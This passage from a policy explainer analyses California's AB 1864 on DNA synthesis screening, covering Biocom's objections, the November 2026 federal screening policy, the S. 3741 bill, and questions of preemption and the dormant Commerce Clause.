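This reply could justify almost any precaution, so its strength depends largely on how burdensome screening is. AB 1864's sponsors said the Framework "imposes minimal burdens on legitimate research". Gammack, whose company screens orders, calls screening operationally costly and says it delays some orders and occasionally means turning away revenue. He still wants it to be mandatory, partly because competitors who skip it can win those orders.

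The signatories of the open letter also want providers to record orders and sequence data, even for sequences that raise no concern on their own. Investigators could then trace a threat that had slipped through screening, and FAI and the other organizers argue that buyers who know this are less likely to attempt misuse. Records would be especially useful if AI-designed sequences prove hard to recognize, because investigators could search old orders once scientists understood what a sequence did.

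## What did industry say, and how do state rules fit with federal ones?

One trade group, Biocom California, opposed AB 1864 on the record and got part of what it wanted. It represents biotechnology, pharmaceutical, medical device, genomics and diagnostics companies, as well as some research institutions. Its position was "oppose unless amended", according to the Assembly Judiciary Committee's analysis for a hearing on 21 April 2026. Companies that make DNA have mostly supported mandatory screening, but usually at the federal level.

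### Biocom's objections and the amendments

Biocom objected first to the health department's role. The February version of AB 1864 let the department replace the 2024 Framework with a later federal law, regulation or guidance if it judged the new standard at least as protective and not unreasonably burdensome. Biocom called this "sweeping authority". It argued that the department had no specialized expertise in biosecurity and that a federal framework could handle the issue better.

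In May, legislators removed the department's power to adopt standards, which answered Biocom's objection. The power was narrower than Biocom made it sound, because the department could only have adopted standards that the federal government had already written. The sponsors had defended it partly as a way to avoid conflicting requirements, and it was the only way California could have moved to a newer federal standard without passing another bill. Biocom wanted federal rules to govern, but the amendment tied California to a federal text that the White House replaced less than six months later.

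The amendment also did not remove the need for expertise, because the Attorney General's office now has to judge whether a company's screening meets the Framework. According to the Assembly's floor analysis of the May version, the state Justice Department expected to need three deputy attorneys general, two legal secretaries and $1 million for outside consultants. The estimated total cost was $1.2 million in the first fiscal year and $2.3 million a year after that.

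Biocom's other objections were technical. It opposed the drop from 200 nucleotides to 50, the duty to detect fragments in separate orders that could together form a sequence of concern, and the expansion of the definition beyond official lists. It also opposed requiring benchtop synthesizers to have built-in screening and real-time tamper detection. Biocom argued that these duties would be expensive for manufacturers, research institutions and small biotechnology companies, and might slow research for "uncertain biosecurity benefits".

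All of these duties survived, but a later amendment delayed the stricter provisions until October 2027. The committee's analysis gives no cost estimate from Biocom or from the sponsors, who claim the burden is minimal, so it is hard to say who was right about cost. The extra false alarms at 50 nucleotides take up staff time, but the new federal policy will require companies that want federally funded customers to screen at that length anyway. The extra cost of California's rule should therefore fall mainly on other companies.

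The May amendments also added the exemption for customers' activities. Many of Biocom's members presumably buy more DNA than they sell, and the exemption seems meant to reassure them. It changed little in practice, since the February bill had put duties only on providers and manufacturers. Another amendment, unfavorable to industry, raised the maximum penalty from $1,000 to $5,000 a day.

It isn't clear whether Biocom formally withdrew its opposition. The floor analysis lists no opposition "to the current version", and the California Senate Judiciary Committee had received none in time for its June hearing. Neither analysis mentions a withdrawal or a change to support. Most likely, the May amendments satisfied Biocom enough that it stopped opposing the bill.

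### Why DNA companies want a mandate

Neither judiciary committee's analysis lists any DNA synthesis company or the IGSC as a supporter or opponent. The industry's public positions are mostly about federal law. Leaders of American synthesis companies signed the June open letter, and the signatories included some IGSC members, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026). Major US synthesis companies have also endorsed legislation covering the whole US market, according to *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, an article by two staff members of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats.

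Companies that screen orders have a commercial reason to ask for regulation, because rivals that skip screening can charge less. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2025) argued in a policy brief that voluntary screening favors companies that avoid its "modest cost". AB 1864's sponsors made the same argument to legislators.

This argument is believable, and it explains why a mandate might give little to fear to companies such as Eurofins Genomics, which already attests to following the 2024 Framework in its *US Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening Compliance*. But it only works if someone catches the companies that don't comply, because a firm that posts an attestation and then screens less than it claims keeps its price advantage. The Engineering Biology Research Consortium (2025) asked for an enforceable framework in its response to the May 2025 executive order.

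Companies' self-interest is another reason to examine their proposals closely. Mehta and Hopkins list regulatory capture, where an industry shapes the rules to suit itself, among the challenges for screening policy. A rule that matched what the biggest providers already do would cost them almost nothing but might be a serious expense for a small competitor.

### The November 2026 federal policy

The White House issued its National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening on 5 November 2026, replacing the 2024 Framework. The policy requires anyone with federal life sciences funding, including organizations that receive it through another grantee, to buy synthetic nucleic acids and benchtop synthesizers only from certified "Adherent Suppliers".

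To qualify, a supplier must send every order of 50 nucleotides or more to a screener that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified. It must also verify its customers, report flagged orders to federal authorities and keep screening records for at least eight years. The Department of Health and Human Services, working with the Department of Agriculture, will publish a list of suppliers that meet the requirements, according to *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, a guide from CITI Program, a company that trains research staff. Buyers can then check a government list instead of relying on a seller's own statement.

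NIST will do most of the technical work. It will write the screening standards, maintain the list of sequences of concern and the algorithm for identifying them, and test whether screeners and suppliers catch what they should. According to NTI, verified screeners must also report flagged orders directly to authorities such as the FBI, so reporting no longer depends on the seller alone.

The rules for benchtop machines are stricter than before. A machine must not run any job that a verified screener hasn't authorized, except for limited offline use under NIST-verified conditions.

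Most of the penalties fall on the buyer. Compliance becomes a condition of federal payment under the False Claims Act, a law against defrauding the government. An institution can lose its funding immediately and be barred from receiving more for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against the whole institution. Universities therefore have a strong reason to control where their laboratories buy DNA.

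王, drawing on an article in *Science*, reported that the policy takes effect in phases over 340 days. Counted from 5 November, that period ends on 11 October 2027, two days before California's stricter provisions begin.

Three scientists quoted in the same report welcomed the policy but found gaps in it. Kevin Esvelt of MIT thought it would make misuse harder, but he called some key wording vague, questioned the 50-nucleotide minimum, and noted that the policy covers only federally funded researchers. He hoped it would lead companies to screen all their customers, and expected it to create a lot of work for institutions' biosafety officers.

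Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins objected that the policy applies only to new benchtop machines. Laboratories already own many older ones, and the policy encourages manufacturers to offer trade-ins or buybacks but doesn't require them to. She thinks screening is necessary but also wants more money for vaccines and hospital preparedness, which would help in a pandemic of any origin.

Drew Endy of Stanford called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but he worried that NIST had a lot to do in a short time without assured funding. The policy makes NIST's duties "subject to the availability of funding". Endy's concern seems the most serious of the criticisms, because the whole system depends on NIST's standards and tests. If NIST's work runs late, buyers could face a deadline with few certified suppliers, or the government could postpone the deadline.

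### Can a company follow both sets of rules?

California's law still refers to the September 2024 text, so a company that sells to both federally funded and private customers in California will have to meet two standards.

| | AB 1864, using the 2024 Framework | November 2026 federal policy |
|---|---|---|
| Which sales count | All sales to customers in California, and all production there | Sales to recipients of federal life sciences funding |
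| Minimum length | 200 nucleotides, then 50 from 13 October 2027 | 50 nucleotides |
| Sequences of concern | Official lists, then also sequences "known to contribute" to disease or toxicity | A list and algorithm that NIST maintains |
| Screening tool | The company's choice | A NIST-verified screener |
| Customer checks | Identity for every order, legitimacy for sequences of concern and benchtop machines | Customer verification |
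| Proof of compliance | The company's public attestation | Federal certification and a public list |
| Reporting | By the company | By the company and the screener |
| Records | Three years | Eight years |
| Benchtop machines | Checks on buyers, with built-in screening from October 2027 | The machine blocks jobs that a verified screener has not authorized |
| Resellers of DNA | Apparently outside the law | Covered |
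| Main penalty | Up to $5,000 a day for the seller | Loss of funding for the buyer |

A company can probably satisfy both federal and California rules by following the stricter one on each point. Keeping records for eight years also meets a three-year requirement, and a company that screens at 50 nucleotides now will be ready for California's change in 2027. Neither NTI nor CITI Program describes any federal requirement that would prevent a company from complying with California's.

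Federal certification won't be enough for California. The company must still post an attestation to the 2024 Framework, a federal document that will be out of date by then. It must also use California's definition of a sequence of concern. If NIST's list leaves out a sequence that the 2024 definition includes, a company that relies only on its federal screener could pass federal tests but violate state law. From October 2027, the company must also review each customer's orders together, whether or not the federal screener does so.

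Under the 2024 Framework, providers can choose their own screening software but should use NIST's standards, where available, to decide whether it is good enough, according to a guide for providers from the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2025). AB 1864 makes each "should" in the Framework mandatory, so NIST's new standards might become binding in California without any change to the law. But a company could argue that AB 1864 also rules out later federal supplements to the Framework, and it is unclear which reading a court would prefer.

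### The Cotton–Klobuchar bill

Congress could replace both arrangements with one rule for every seller. Senators Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, introduced S. 3741, the U.S. Senate's *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026). Regardless of how the customer is funded, it would apply to companies that make and sell synthetic nucleic acids to anyone in the United States, and to makers and resellers of synthesis equipment.

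The bill would give the Secretary of Commerce one year to write regulations requiring companies to screen orders against a federal list of sequences of concern and verify each customer's identity and legitimacy. The Secretary would also set up a system, which a single state could not easily build, for companies to share information about potentially concerning orders while protecting customers' privacy. This could reveal patterns in orders spread across several companies.

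The government would audit companies and test them at random intervals. A company that failed would have a grace period to fix the problem and could then lose its compliant status. The Attorney General could sue individuals who violated the rules for up to $500,000 and organizations for up to $750,000. At California's maximum rate, a company's penalties would reach $750,000 after 150 days.

S. 3741 also addresses some of the concerns Biocom raised in California. Universities and other institutions with a good record could get faster reviews, and the Secretary would exempt clearly harmless products from customer screening. Companies could ask the government for help with ambiguous results. The Secretary would have to update the regulations at least every two years, whereas California's standard is fixed.

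The bill has not passed. On 12 November, NTI described it as one of two bipartisan bills that Congress still needed to combine. The other, H.R. 10197, went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee after its introduction on 31 August, according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197 (119th)* (2026). Both bills will lapse if they haven't passed by the time the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. NTI is already aiming for a law early in the next Congress.

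### Preemption and the Commerce Clause

Federal law can displace state law, which is called preemption. Congress can do this with an explicit clause, but S. 3741 doesn't contain one. Its only provision about existing rules replaces voluntary federal guidance. AB 1864 is a binding state law, and it would stay in force even if the federal document it copies no longer had any federal status.

Courts can also find preemption without an explicit clause, mainly where a company can't obey both laws or where the state law obstructs what Congress was trying to do. Neither seems likely under the text of S. 3741, since a company could follow both a federal rule and California's. That could change once the Commerce Department writes detailed regulations, or if Congress adds a preemption clause before passing the bill. The November 2026 policy is a weaker basis for preemption than a statute, because it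 sets conditions on grants and doesn't regulate private sales.

If federal law doesn't preempt a state's screening law, the main constitutional question is whether the state law violates the dormant Commerce Clause, which limits state laws that burden interstate trade. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's staff relied mainly on *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross*. In that case, pork producers challenged a California law that banned the sale of pork from pigs kept in very small spaces, wherever the farm was. The Supreme Court rejected the challenge, even though most of the farms, and so most of the cost, were outside California.

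Under AB 1864, a DNA company in Massachusetts has to screen when it sells to Californian customers, just as a farm in Iowa has to meet California's rules for pork it sells there. California's case may be stronger for AB 1864 than for the pork rules, because protecting residents from a pathogen is a more concrete local benefit than preventing cruelty to animals on distant farms.

A challenger could still argue that the burden is "clearly excessive", a test that the staff quoted from *South Dakota v. Wayfair*, a 2018 case on sales tax. The challenger would need evidence of high costs. The new federal policy makes such costs harder to show for companies with federally funded customers, because those companies will soon have to do much of the same screening. The challenge would be stronger if several more states passed laws with conflicting technical requirements, but so far California's is the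 only one of its kind.

### One national rule or several state ones?

A national rule would suit this industry better. Companies ship DNA across state lines, and a customer in Nevada can be as dangerous as one in California. NIST can also test screening software in a way that a state attorney general can't. Mehta and Hopkins expect foreign companies to adopt screening if they need it to sell to American customers, so a national rule would give the United States more influence abroad. Biocom and Governor Newsom, in his 2021 veto, had reason to prefer federal rules.

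Congress hasn't passed a federal screening law. The existing federal policy arrived 15 months late, doesn't cover privately funded buyers, and could change under another president. California's law, AB 1864, now covers those buyers in one large market. Companies that sell nationwide may find it simpler to screen every customer than to sort them by state, although AB 1864 doesn't require them to screen customers outside California.

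*Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) sets out goals for 2030 on behalf of Sentinel Bio, a biosecurity funder. The goals are for more than 80 percent of companies to screen both orders and customers, and for 90 percent of providers to identify sequences of concern correctly in realistic tests. AB 1864 should help with the first goal, but only the federal policy includes tests, and companies with no federally funded customers can ignore that policy.

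On balance, the case for state action is good until Congress acts, but it weakens if other states write their own technical standards instead of sharing one. California could reduce duplication by amending AB 1864 to accept federal certification as proof of compliance. The bill would still cover private customers, and the Attorney General could concentrate on sellers without a certificate. The amendment would be worth making only once NIST had the money to run the tests that certification depends on.
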